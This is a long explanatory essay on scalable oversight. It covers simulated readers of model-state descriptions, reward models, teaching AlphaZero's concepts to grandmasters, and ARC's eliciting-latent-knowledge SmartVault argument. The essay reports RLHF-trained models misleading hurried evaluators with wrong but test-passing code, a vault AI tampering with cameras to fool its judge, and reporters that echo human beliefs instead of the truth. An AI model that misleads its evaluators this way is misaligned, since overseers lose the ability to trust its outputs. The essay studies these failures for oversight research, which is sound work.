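# Simulated human readers of machine-state descriptions in scalable oversight

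## The problem: a description of a machine's state and nobody able to read it

Scalable oversight is the area of AI safety research concerned with supervising AI systems on matters people cannot reliably judge unaided. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform us at most of the skills a task needs. The best-known proposals help the human overseer by having two models argue opposite sides in front of them, or by having one model critique another's work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes techniques by which less capable systems may oversee more capable ones, but adds that these might not scale to superhuman systems. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield,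 2026) reports no documented case of a frontier laboratory using a scalable oversight protocol in production.

Debate and critique evaluate a system's outputs, but its internal state may contain more information. A neural network computes a long series of numbers, called activations, between its input and its output. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) reviews earlier work showing that researchers can sometimes predict from activations whether a statement is true, even when the model's output is false. An overseer with access to the activations could use this information as well as the output to supervise the model. But nobody can read the raw numbers, so something has to turn them into a description, and the description may itself use terms that no ordinary person can follow. One possible solution is a simulated reader, a model trained to label such descriptions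 as a suitably prepared person would.

### What a reward model already does

Copying a human judge is nothing new. The usual way of training a language model on human preferences already contains a model of the people who give the preferences. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, showed paid labellers a Reddit post with two summaries and asked which was better. On a collection that grew to nearly 65,000 comparisons they trained a reward model, a network that gives any summary y of a post x a score r(x, y). Training minimises the average of

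−log σ( r(x, preferred summary) − r(x, rejected summary) )

where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The gap between two scores then stands for the log odds that a labeller would pick one summary over the other. Finally, Stiennon and colleagues trained the summarising model to earn high scores. During that step no person judges each summary; the reward model does it in the labellers' place.

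The reward model predicted a labeller's preferences about as well as another labeller would. On news articles, which its preference training had not included, the version with 6.7 billion parameters agreed with labellers 66.5% of the time, while two labellers agreed with each other 66.9% of the time. Neither figure is high, since a coin flip would get 50%. When the researchers optimised a summariser heavily for the scores of an earlier reward model, labellers at first liked the results better, then worse, and eventually the scores ran opposite to their preferences.

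All these figures measure agreement between judges, not truth. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) had already noted that when the same labellers train and evaluate a model, success "does not show that those human evaluations capture what we really care about". In that project, when the researchers and their labellers chose among four texts, they picked the same one 38% of the time on the sentiment task and 46% on summaries, compared with 25% expected by chance.

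This is tolerable for summaries, because anyone can check a summary by reading the post, but checking a description of an internal state is not as easy.

### From internal state to label

Supervision of this kind runs through a chain:

internal state → describer → description → reader → label

Suppose a coding model submits a patch, and its operators want to know whether the model represents the patch as broken. A component called the describer turns the model's internal state into a description that a reader can take in. Here the description is a list of the two hundred concepts most active in the network while it wrote the patch, with a strength for each, but it could also be a paragraph of text, a plot or a probabilistic model. A reader, human or machine, goes through the description and answers yes or no. The operators can use this answer, called the label, to block the patch or to train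 the coding model.

A simulated reader reads the description in the person's place. It is a specialised simulated reader if the person it copies has trained in the description's format or has had time and help to use the description. Both differ from the "human simulator" in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), which is a model that fails by reporting what a person would believe instead of what is true.

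No single paper seems to propose the whole arrangement; searches in early December 2026 found only parts of it. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) trains simulated users to write a hidden evaluation, including a rating, before each of their turns in a conversation. The evaluations are meant to match those of real people, but they are evaluations of chat answers. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) adds a separate channel to a language model that answers questions about the assistant's behaviour. The correct answers used to train the channel come from judging samples of that behaviour that it cannot see, so it does not imitate a human reader. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* models what human evaluators believe when they watch an AI act.

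The final label can be wrong for three reasons. First, the description may be false. If the describer put "all tests pass" near the top of the list when the network did not represent that, even a perfect reader would give the wrong label. Second, the reader may be unable to understand a true description because the evidence is scattered over forty concepts that have no counterpart in human vocabulary. This problem is usually called ontology mismatch. Third, the simulated reader may misread a true description that a person would have read correctly.

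The operators see only the label, so they cannot tell whether the description was false, people could not read it, or the simulated reader was a bad copy of the person. They would need a separate test for each. To catch a false description, they could alter the network's state and see whether its behaviour changes as the description implies. To find out whether people can read the descriptions, they could have people label some whose correct label is already known. To catch a bad copy, they could compare the simulated reader's labels with the person's on descriptions that were not used in training.

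*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), a paper on evaluating explanations of AI models, observes that most metrics check an explanation against the model's behaviour but not whether it communicates anything to an evaluator. An explanation could score very well on those metrics and still be unintelligible to everyone who has to use it. The exception is simulatability, which measures how much an explanation helps a reader predict the model's outputs, and so mixes the truth of the explanation with the skill of the reader.

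### Fidelity and accuracy

Fidelity is how often a simulated reader gives the label that the human it simulates would give, while accuracy is how often a label is true, whoever gave it.

Suppose labellers must answer yes or no to each of 1,000 descriptions, all of them true. The numbers here are again invented. Ordinary labellers can parse 700 of the descriptions and label 95% of those correctly, which gives 665 right answers. They guess on the other 300 and get 150 right, for a total of 815, or 81.5%. A model that copies them perfectly also scores 81.5%, and further training on their labels won't improve its accuracy as long as it keeps copying them perfectly. A specialist who can parse 900 and labels 95% of those correctly gets 855 right, plus 50 by guessing, so a model that copies the specialist perfectly scores 90.5%.

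The copy of the specialist would look like a poor simulation if it were measured against the ordinary labellers. It matches them about half the time on the 300 descriptions where they guess, so its fidelity to them is at most 85%. A fidelity score is therefore of little use unless we know whose labels it was measured against.

Guessing also makes it unclear what counts as a perfect copy of the labellers. If they choose between two labels at random, no model can predict their individual choices. It can only match how often they choose each label, and it will agree with them on about half of the 300. Another labeller would do no better. This is why the 66.5% agreement between model and labellers that Stiennon and colleagues measured is meaningful only when compared with the 66.9% agreement between labellers.

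We also can't rely on the model's output to show which labels are guesses. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that reward models score two answers about as far apart when annotators disagree over which is better as when they agree, even after training on every annotator's vote. A simulated reader with this defect would produce labels for the 300 unreadable descriptions that look as certain as its labels for the 700 readable ones.

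### Whose labels, and where they come from

Going from 81.5% to 90.5% requires many specialist labels to train on. Even for Reddit summaries, Stiennon and colleagues used thousands of labeller hours to build their training set, and each doubling of the data raised the reward model's accuracy at predicting labellers by only about 1.1%. If nobody can understand a description, nobody can label it, and a simulated reader has no labels to learn from. This seems to me the main objection to simulated readers, because labels are missing exactly where ordinary labellers fail and a substitute would be most useful.

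Still, labellers do not have to understand everything. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* proposes interpreting people's feedback with the help of a model of what they believe about the AI's behaviour. For this to work in the paper's formal setting, the human must sometimes believe that a bad feature is present, for every bad feature that can occur. If the same condition applied to internal states, labellers could miss a model's awareness of a broken patch in most descriptions, provided that some made it clear enough to recognise, but the method would not work for a feature that no one ever recognises.

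How far the supply stretches depends on whom the simulated reader is meant to copy. The possible targets are:

- An ordinary labeller. The labels are cheap, and the copy inherits the guesses.
- A trained specialist. Somebody first has to learn the format, which assumes that people can learn it at all, and specialists' hours are scarce. Today's standard is low: the audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose, in which AI developers must show that they understand their own work, do not ask for more insight into model internals than prevails in the industry.
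- A person with unlimited time. No such person exists to give even one label. One could collect labels after ten minutes, an hour and a week of study and train a model to extrapolate, but nothing would check the far end of the extrapolation.
- An amplified human, meaning a person helped by many model copies that each handle a small part of the task. Here computation buys the labels, and their quality depends on whether the task splits into parts.

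There is some evidence that AI help improves human labels. Bowman and colleagues gave people hard multiple-choice questions and an unreliable chat assistant. People using the assistant scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. But the results came from only four people on each of two tasks, and the questions were about exam subjects and short stories, not activations.

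The research design called sandwiching suggests a way to use less of experts' time. Non-experts try to get reliable work out of a model without expert input, and experts only grade the result at the end of each round. Grading a sample takes far fewer expert hours than labelling a training set. But it still requires experts, and there are none for a format that nobody has learned.

### How a copy can beat the people it copies

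A slightly unfaithful copy can score above the 81.5% that limited the perfect copy in the example. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) explains why. Suppose each of k labellers is equally likely to label any given item x. The model that best fits their labels gives each answer y its average probability among them, (1/k) Σ fᵢ(y|x). Expected score is linear in these probabilities, so the model's score is the average of the labellers' scores, which cannot exceed the best labeller's score. But if the model always gives its most probable answer, it is in effect taking a majority vote, which can be right more often than any single labeller.

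Zhang and colleagues tried this on chess, training models to predict moves in online games between players rated below a cap. The models with caps of 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500 when they nearly always chose their most probable move. A model with a cap of 1500 did not outperform the players in its data. Zhang and colleagues suspect that a lack of diversity is the reason, because a 1000-rated player may play like a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, while a 1500-rated player does not play like a 2000-rated player who makes them.

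In the invented example, a vote among readers could remove nearly all the slips on the 700 readable descriptions, if the slips are independent. It wouldn't help on the other 300, where readers are guessing at random. Overall accuracy would rise from 81.5% to 85%.

How much a panel helps therefore depends largely on whether all labellers find the same 300 descriptions unreadable. If each labeller were unable to read a different, random 300, about 81.5% of them would label any given description correctly, and the majority vote of a large panel would almost always be right. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, produced an extreme version of this effect with synthetic data. They generated text from 100 artificial experts, each of which knew only 20% of the facts about a fictional world and made random errors about the rest. A model trained on the text completed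 over 80% of the facts correctly, because the experts who knew a fact agreed on it, while the others' errors were spread across different wrong answers.

Shared errors do not scatter. Pooling specialisms can get round this, if the people who know a subject are also the ones who supply most of the labels on it. For two experts a and b, Abreu and colleagues show that the model can beat both only if

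(rₐ − r_b) × (gₐ − g_b)

is positive on average over the test questions, where r is how well an expert answers a question and g is the chance that the training answer comes from that expert. In their experiments each expert knew 1% or 10% of the facts, and the model still came close to perfect accuracy, given enough experts who wrote mostly within their fields. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, has a homelier case: a model that learns children's scans from a paediatric radiologist and animals' scans from a veterinary one could outperform either of them overall. He also points out that on some subjects, such as conspiracy theories, the people who talk most may know least. For anyone collecting labels on internal states, the practical lesson is to let labellers skip what they cannot parse. A forced guess counts as a vote.

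Averaging and pooling can make a model better than the best individual labeller. Cunningham sets a harder standard, beating whichever human is best on each question, and argues that this requires something more: interpolating between what different people know, having better prior assumptions than theirs, or using tacit knowledge that they have but cannot state. Abreu and colleagues tested a form of interpolation with questions that required one fact from each of two experts, so that no single expert could answer them. Their model got 34% right, compared with 20% for a shortcut baseline, and over 60% when it could write out the intermediate step.

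That is progress beyond any one source, but somebody in the training data knew each fact. If a description uses concepts that no labeller has, there may be no such facts to combine. Zhang and colleagues note a similar limit on their own result, which they say offers no evidence that a model can devise solutions beyond a human expert. The chess models had removed other people's blunders. Someone would have to learn the concepts in the 300 descriptions that nobody understands before labelling them.

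## Chess grandmasters and AlphaZero: training people to read a machine's concepts

A simulated reader can copy a specialist only if such specialists exist, which depends on whether people can learn a machine's concepts. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025; preprint 2023) tested this in chess. The researchers extracted concepts from AlphaZero's activations and taught them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

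AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without training on human games. It combines a neural network, which rates positions and proposes moves, with a search through possible continuations. Much of what the network represents is familiar to people. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath and colleagues, 2022) showed that many human chess concepts can be predicted accurately from the network's activations. Schut and colleagues looked for concepts that the machine has and people lack. They found a first sign of such concepts by running positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network and counting the independent directions that each set of activations spanned. In layer 19, the activations from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 directions and those from the human games spanned 7,857.

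That is a rough proxy, since a direction may not correspond to a concept. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar finding in another grandmaster-level network. The network's early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50–65% in the deeper layers.

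### Finding a concept in the activations

Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge and represent it as a vector v, a direction in the space of activations. To find one, they take a position and compare the continuation that AlphaZero's search prefers with a continuation that it rejects. If some concept motivates the preferred plan, it should be more strongly present along that line than along the other. This gives an optimisation problem:

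minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every move t

Here z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations t moves into the preferred and rejected lines, and ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries. Keeping ‖v‖₁ small pushes most entries to zero, which removes irrelevant information. When the point of a plan is to avoid something, the inequality is reversed. Rejected lines that branch off after one or two moves add further constraints, which makes v less likely to mix several concepts. The starting positions are ones where two versions of AlphaZero of slightly different strength disagree about the best move, so that the concepts come from late in training.

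The researchers search for other positions in which the same v satisfies the same inequalities, then show a person those positions along with AlphaZero's continuations. These worked examples are the description, in the sense used earlier, and the method produces no verbal one.

One example shows why such concepts are hard to put into words. In an opening position, a grandmaster chose the natural move of developing a bishop to e3. AlphaZero first puts the bishop on g5, provokes Black into attacking it with a pawn, and only then retreats to e3. The benefit of this detour appears a few moves later. Because the pawn's advance has weakened Black's king, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and have the better position. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not moved. Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both old ideas, but the combination surprised the grandmaster,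 and Schut and colleagues admit that their explanations may not capture it fully.

### A network in place of the pupil

Most of the vectors are no use for teaching. Some stand for things every player knows, and others fit a single position. World champions have little time to sort through them, so Schut and colleagues had a second network do it:

1. They collect positions that exemplify the concept and split them at random into a training set and a test set.
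2. As the student they take an earlier saved version of AlphaZero, the latest one whose top move matches the finished program's on fewer than 20% of the test positions. It understands chess but does not yet know the concept.
3. They train the student on the training positions to match AlphaZero's probabilities over moves. The loss is Σ KL(π_AlphaZero(x), π_student(x)), where KL measures how far one probability distribution lies from another.
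4. They count how often the student now picks AlphaZero's move on the test positions, and compare it with a student that trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts. A second filter, for novelty, tested whether directions from AlphaZero's games reconstruct v better than directions from human games do. It removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

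The student network is already a crude stand-in for a human reader. Nobody trained it to resemble a grandmaster, and it shares its architecture and early training with the program whose concepts it has to learn. It may therefore quickly learn concepts that would baffle a person and fail to learn some that a person could grasp. Schut and colleagues showed the grandmasters only concepts that had passed the student filter, so the study cannot show whether the filter predicts what people will learn. Testing that would have required teaching the players some of the rejected concepts too.

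### Thirteen concepts, four players

In the first phase, each grandmaster solved puzzles for three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. In the second, they studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's continuations. In the third, they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Puzzles were randomly split between the first and third phases, and the players were never told which concept a puzzle belonged to. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

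| Grandmaster | Before teaching | After teaching | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

The paper reports a gain of 6 points for the fourth player, which would be correct for a score of 7 out of 16. Together, the players went from 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%).

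Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and fell on 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small, because eight rises and two falls with a net gain of 11 puzzles imply a standard error of at least 0.32 across the 13 concepts. The average gain would then be at most 2.7 standard errors. That is still significant by the usual test, but it is much weaker evidence against luck than the reported standard error would imply.

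The bigger weakness is the lack of a control group. No one solved both sets of puzzles without the teaching in between, and no one studied random AlphaZero positions instead of the selected ones, although the student network was given that comparison. This matters because a student network trained on one concept's positions also improved on random positions, so part of what it learned was general. The grandmasters may likewise have learned to look for odd, slow moves whenever a puzzle came from AlphaZero. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, but reply that players at this level search for non-obvious ideas anyway. They also mention uneven puzzle difficulty and overthinking. Each player had a different set of concepts, so a player who improved more may have had easier concepts or may have learned faster. In the abstract, Schut and colleagues call the human study preliminary and a proof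 of concept, which seems right.

Even if the result holds, it shows only that the grandmasters learned to choose moves that agree with a concept. An overseer would have to recognise from a description that a concept is active and work out what this implies about the system, and nobody tested the players on that.

### Evaluators with ten minutes and a persuasive machine

The grandmasters had plenty of time for each puzzle, and no one had trained AlphaZero to win their approval. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied people who had limited time to judge models trained to win human approval. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) is the training described earlier, which uses a model of human preferences. The experiment is dated, and its models had 7 billion parameters, but few others have measured human error rates before and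 after models were trained this way.

In the reading task, 35 experienced readers hired online saw a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (word fragments), a question with two possible answers, and a model's answer and argument. They had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the programming task, 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. Each task used 250 questions, and the evaluators did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF. They earned more money for correct decisions.

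RLHF barely improved the models' correctness, but evaluators approved the outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often. The evaluators' errors rose as follows. False positives are wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, counted on questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

| Task and source of reward | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | False positives, before → after |
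|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained for the task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preference model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluators did worse than a coin flip in the first row, even though they were making an effort. Readers used the full three minutes both times, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's outputs (558 seconds against 540). The questions were also within human ability, because people without a time limit supplied the correct answers on the reading task.

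The programming reward was a simulated evaluator. Wen and colleagues had no large collection of human verdicts on programs, so they based the reward on how they saw their subjects work. The subjects wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the reward checked whether a program passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark. Its verdicts correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, close to the correlation between two people's verdicts (0.63) and higher than the correlation between human verdicts and whether the programs were actually correct (0.49). Training against this close simulation of hurried evaluators taught the model to get past them by writing wrong programs that passed all three to five of the tests people devised, in tangled code that was hard to check by reading.

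Reading the model's activations did not help either. A detector had identified flawed programs almost perfectly in a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but a similar detector did little better than chance on the RLHF model. Either the detector read the wrong activations or the RLHF model did not represent its programs as wrong. In the second case, no true description of the model's state could have warned a reader.

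How much of this is due to ordinary RLHF is disputed. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), examined the code and found that training cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough to answer the question, as judged by GPT-4o. The reward model was not given the story. The model therefore usually could not work out the right answer and was not rewarded for accuracy, so it could improve its reward only by sounding right. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full text, switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% in the one setting they reran. With the newer model but the shortened stories, accuracy stayed near chance, but it no longer fell as reward rose. They did not repeat the human study.

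Wen and colleagues replied, in a response published with the online critique, that such truncation is common in training software and that withholding the story imitates evaluators who have no time to check long references. Some evaluators do work that way, but the original paper presented its set-up as standard practice and did not mention the cuts. The reading results are therefore poor evidence that ordinary RLHF produces misleading models. The programming results are weakened less. The critique also reports truncated prompts there, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. The measurements of people hold regardless of how the model came to write its answers. Given a fluent argument and three minutes, the readers accepted most of the trained model's wrong answers.

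More recent experiments without RLHF support the same conclusion. In a test reported in *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI judge's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings with planted errors. They caught 44% of the errors and raised false alarms on 10% of the correct ratings. They caught larger errors more often, but still only 55% of those that were four points off. They also rarely acted on what they noticed, revising their own ratings in 21% of cases where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised a coding agent while researchers recorded their gaze and physiological signals. Participants were often highly confident while missing silent defects, and some misread evidence of a defect that was in view.

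*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) redesigned the record of an AI agent's steps to spell out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt surer of their decisions, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. More time to investigate can have a similar effect. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), participants who did online research became more confident in a system's answers even when the answers were wrong. One protocol in that paper, which presented arguments for both possible answers, improved accuracy in the cases where the model was wrong, but not overall.

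### Training people instead of models

The grandmasters had advantages that most overseers will not have. They belong to the top 0.004% of ranked players and already knew nearly everything except the new concept. They could check AlphaZero's answer by following its line to the end, whereas a silent defect in a program gives no such feedback. They also used the same board positions as AlphaZero, so Schut and colleagues could teach by pointing to positions and moves, without a shared vocabulary. For a language model, passages of text could replace positions, but often nothing corresponds to the winning continuation, which shows a learner what the concept is good for.

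Training specialists this way would also be expensive. In the invented example of the coding model, a description listed two hundred concepts. At three or four concepts per course, a specialist would need at least fifty courses like the grandmasters' to cover them, and would fail to improve on some, as the players did on 5 of 13. A new version of the model might need a new curriculum. It would be cheaper to teach each specialist a few concepts, let them label only descriptions that depend on those concepts, and train one simulated reader on the pooled labels. This kind of pooling worked for Abreu and colleagues with synthetic experts. But the grandmasters still disagreed with AlphaZero on more than half of the final puzzles, so anyone who tries this should test each specialist on known cases before collecting labels.

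The student network could also replace the human readers, since it learned the concepts and takes little compute to run. But it learned by copying AlphaZero's choices, so its agreement with AlphaZero is not independent evidence that those choices are good. In chess, someone can check those choices by playing the position out. If a coding model represents a broken patch as sound, a student trained to match that model will make the same mistake.

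Schut and colleagues suggest that grandmasters might learn more if they had unlimited time or could play moves against AlphaZero and see its replies. Both are worth trying, although Christiano and colleagues argue that in the worst case no amount of teaching would let people learn everything a model knows.

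## The SmartVault: when a model trained on human labels learns to say what people would believe

That argument comes from a 2021 report by Christiano and colleagues for the Alignment Research Center (ARC). They consider models whose predictions depend on facts the models do not state, and call the problem of getting at those facts eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). The main failure they examine is a model that has learned to imitate its human labellers. Since a simulated reader's whole purpose is to imitate human labellers, the argument bears directly on whether such a reader could work.

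### The vault and its reporter

The SmartVault is an imaginary building that protects a diamond. It has a camera and many actuators. No person knows how to operate all of them, so an AI does. The AI is built around a predictor, a model that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions and predicts the footage that would follow. People judge samples of predicted footage, another model learns to predict their judgments, and a search picks the actions whose predicted footage scores best.

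The vault therefore already contains a simulated human judge, and the search can exploit the judge's blind spots. A plan that stops a robber looks good on camera, but so does one that swaps the diamond for a fake or tampers with the camera. The predictor must account for the trick, or it would predict that the camera will show an empty pedestal. More cameras would make tampering harder, but Christiano and colleagues think it is dangerous to need ever more sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI.

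They would rather ask the system what happened. A reporter is a component added to the predictor's internal computation that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" During training, a weak AI operates the vault in ways simple enough for people to follow. People watch the footage and answer the questions, and the reporter learns to give the same answers. The hope is that the reporter will still answer correctly when a stronger AI carries out plans that nobody can follow.

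The reporter acts as both describer and reader, turning the internal state directly into a label without producing a description that a person could inspect.

### Two reporters with the same score

Christiano and colleagues test ideas through a game in which a builder proposes a way to train the reporter. A breaker then describes a possible world where this training produces a reporter that gives plainly wrong answers, even though the predictor has the information to answer correctly. One such world, however unlikely, is enough to reject the proposal. They use this strict standard because a method that works on today's systems might fail soon after systems become more capable than people, leaving no time to find another.

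In the breaker's main test case, both the predictor and the people reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables, or nodes, with arrows that show which variables depend directly on which. Each node comes with the probabilities of its possible values, given the values of its "parents", the nodes whose arrows point to it. Multiplying these gives the probability of a complete situation:

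P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

Inference means fixing the nodes one has observed and working out the probabilities of the rest.

A small example, with invented numbers, shows how two nets can disagree about the same footage. A guard's net has two nodes: whether the diamond is in the vault, and whether the camera shows it. The guard starts out 90% sure that the diamond is safe. The camera, the guard believes, shows a diamond 99% of the time if it is there and 1% of the time if it is not. When the screen shows a diamond, the guard's confidence rises to

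(0.9 × 0.99) / (0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01) ≈ 99.9%.

The predictor's net also has a node for the voltage on a wire inside the camera. The planned actions set that voltage to a value that freezes the picture, and a thief then takes the diamond. The frozen footage doesn't show what happens to the diamond, so the predictor's net gives it a 2% chance of still being there.

A reporter could answer the question in two ways. The direct translator maps the predictor's nodes onto human ones. The predictor may have a node for every point in space, recording what is there, while a person has a single node for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The direct translator checks the points, sets the human node to match, and answers no. The human simulator takes only the footage and the actions from the predictor, works out what a person would conclude from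 them, and answers yes.

Let z be the predictor's state, o(z) the footage and actions contained in it, and H the way people draw conclusions from footage and actions. The human simulator computes H(o(z)), and the direct translator computes some other function, T(z). The training labels are also H(o(z)), because people produced them by watching footage. The two reporters give the same answer wherever people are right, so training favors neither. But when people make a systematic mistake, the human simulator reproduces it and the direct translator is penalized for not doing so. If 20 of 10,000 labels contain such mistakes, the human simulator can score 100% and the direct translator at most 99.8%. Careful labelling can at best make their scores equal.

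*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formalizes both halves of this as theorems. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every "robustly capable" agent (roughly, one that still scores well when conditions shift) simulates the evaluator. If the evaluator is flawless in training but errs elsewhere, and training doesn't favor any of the agents that do equally well on the training data, it may still produce one that simulates the evaluator. The second theorem doesn't establish how often this happens. The evaluator need not be human, so the theorems should also cover a reporter trained on labels from a simulated reader. That case may be worse, because a network produces the simulated reader's mistakes and another network can probably learn them.

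Christiano and colleagues are not very worried about labelling errors. Developers could penalise an answer only when people find it unambiguously worse than some alternative, so that an honest reporter isn't penalised for arbitrary differences in wording or confidence. They could train a critic to point out how a label might be wrong. They could find the few labels that most affect the reporter's answers in disputed cases, then recheck or discard them. A reporter that learns from 10,000 examples could tolerate an error rate well below one in 10,000. But these remedies help only if training would produce the direct translator when the labels are perfect, and the report finds no method that guarantees this.

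Christiano and colleagues accept that real networks do not reason with tidy Bayes nets. But nothing rules out a network that works partly this way, and they doubt that messier reasoning would make an honest reporter easier to train.

### Better labels, and where each attempt fails

A reporter that simulates someone watching the footage would no longer get a perfect score if the labels came from someone who knew more than the footage shows. The report tries three ways to find such a labeller.

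The first is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label what really happened. Suppose the camera has a hundred software vulnerabilities that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and uses 9. Someone watching thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds no trace of them and concludes that nothing is wrong. A reporter that simulates the watcher gets the question wrong, while the direct translator gets it right.

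But the operator found the trick using ordinary human concepts, and could have explained it to the watcher. A reporter can therefore get a perfect score by simulating a more thorough watcher who checks for all hundred vulnerabilities. It will fail only when the AI uses something no person knows about, such as a fact about transistors that lets it corrupt the camera's memory under conditions that look harmless. The training set contains no such cases, because no human operator could have created them.

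Science might close this gap. In the next proposal, AI assistants suggest hypotheses, run experiments and explain the results until the operator understands transistors too. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that these assistants are honest and work as well as anyone could hope, but they object to the amount of computation required. The predictor learned through gradient descent, the repeated small adjustment of a network's numbers to reduce its errors, whereas people learn through explanations, and there is no reason to expect both methods to produce the same knowledge for the same amount of computation. A future version of AlphaFold, the system that predicts how proteins fold, might take much less computation to train than a system that could also explain why a given protein folds as it does. They do not accept a solution that needs far more computation than the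 unsafe system it replaces. Within that limit, a reporter can score perfectly by simulating the best-informed person the assistants could produce, and it will still miss whatever that person cannot understand.

The worst-case claim about teaching is thus narrower than it sounds. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* summarizes the hard cases as ones where people could probably come to understand the missing facts with enough time or help, but not with the computation available.

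The last proposal, imitative generalisation, avoids explanation. Its algorithm would search for the changes to people's own Bayes net that let them predict the footage best, and a person using the improved net would label the data. Because gradient descent does the search, the improved net should be about as good as the predictor's. But the net that predicts best might have no node for "diamond" or "robber", so a person could use it to predict every frame and still have no way to answer the question.

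This is ontology mismatch in its original setting. The question and the possible answers remain in plain human terms, and only the evidence is in unfamiliar ones. Christiano and colleagues give tidy examples, such as a machine that represents atoms where people think of solid objects, or one that forecasts society from principles about how ideas spread, without representing any individual's beliefs. They worry more about untidy cases, in which the machine's concepts are neither finer nor coarser than ours and may not look like concepts at all. They cite large language models, where researchers recognise some of the internal structure but little of the rest.

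Christiano and colleagues see some hope of resolving the mismatch. They imagine that aliens simulating our universe give us the program. Discovering its rules from the inside might have taken us tens of thousands of years. With the running program and its video output, we might work out within a few years which parts correspond to people and tables, and the right correspondence might be obvious once found. They don't expect anyone to have time for this in practice, but they want to describe a procedure that a team could follow in principle and use it to define what the reporter should learn.

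A simulated reader could aim at the same target by extrapolating from people who had studied the machine for hours or weeks to someone who had studied it for years. The vault argument shows why this is risky. Two extrapolations might work equally well on every question that someone could check, and one of them might still go wrong on the others.

### Penalties on the reporter itself

ARC suspects that better data alone cannot solve the problem, and that training must also take account of how the reporter computes its answers. One idea is to penalise complexity, because the human simulator has to contain a model of human reasoning, while the direct translator needs only a kind of dictionary. But the dictionary grows with the predictor's net while the model of human reasoning stays the same size, so with a large enough predictor the penalty favours the human simulator.

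Penalising computation time looks somewhat better. The human simulator must run a person's full inference even to answer one question, while the direct translator can reuse what the predictor has already computed. The penalty fails if the training questions are easy for people and the direct translator has to search, say, ten trillion nodes in the predictor. Christiano and colleagues are less sure of this counterexample, because someone might find questions that force the human simulator into inference too slow to be worthwhile. In 2021 Christiano put the chance that the worst-case problem has a solution at about 50%.

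### When a simulated reader becomes a human simulator

A human simulator works from the observations alone, whereas a simulated reader is supposed to work from a description of the internal state, which may contain evidence that no camera recorded. If d(z) is the description and R is the way a trained person reads it, a simulated reader should compute R(d(z)) instead of H(o(z)). It can then give the right answer about a frozen camera even though it imitates a human. Whether it does depends on what the description contains and how the reader uses it.

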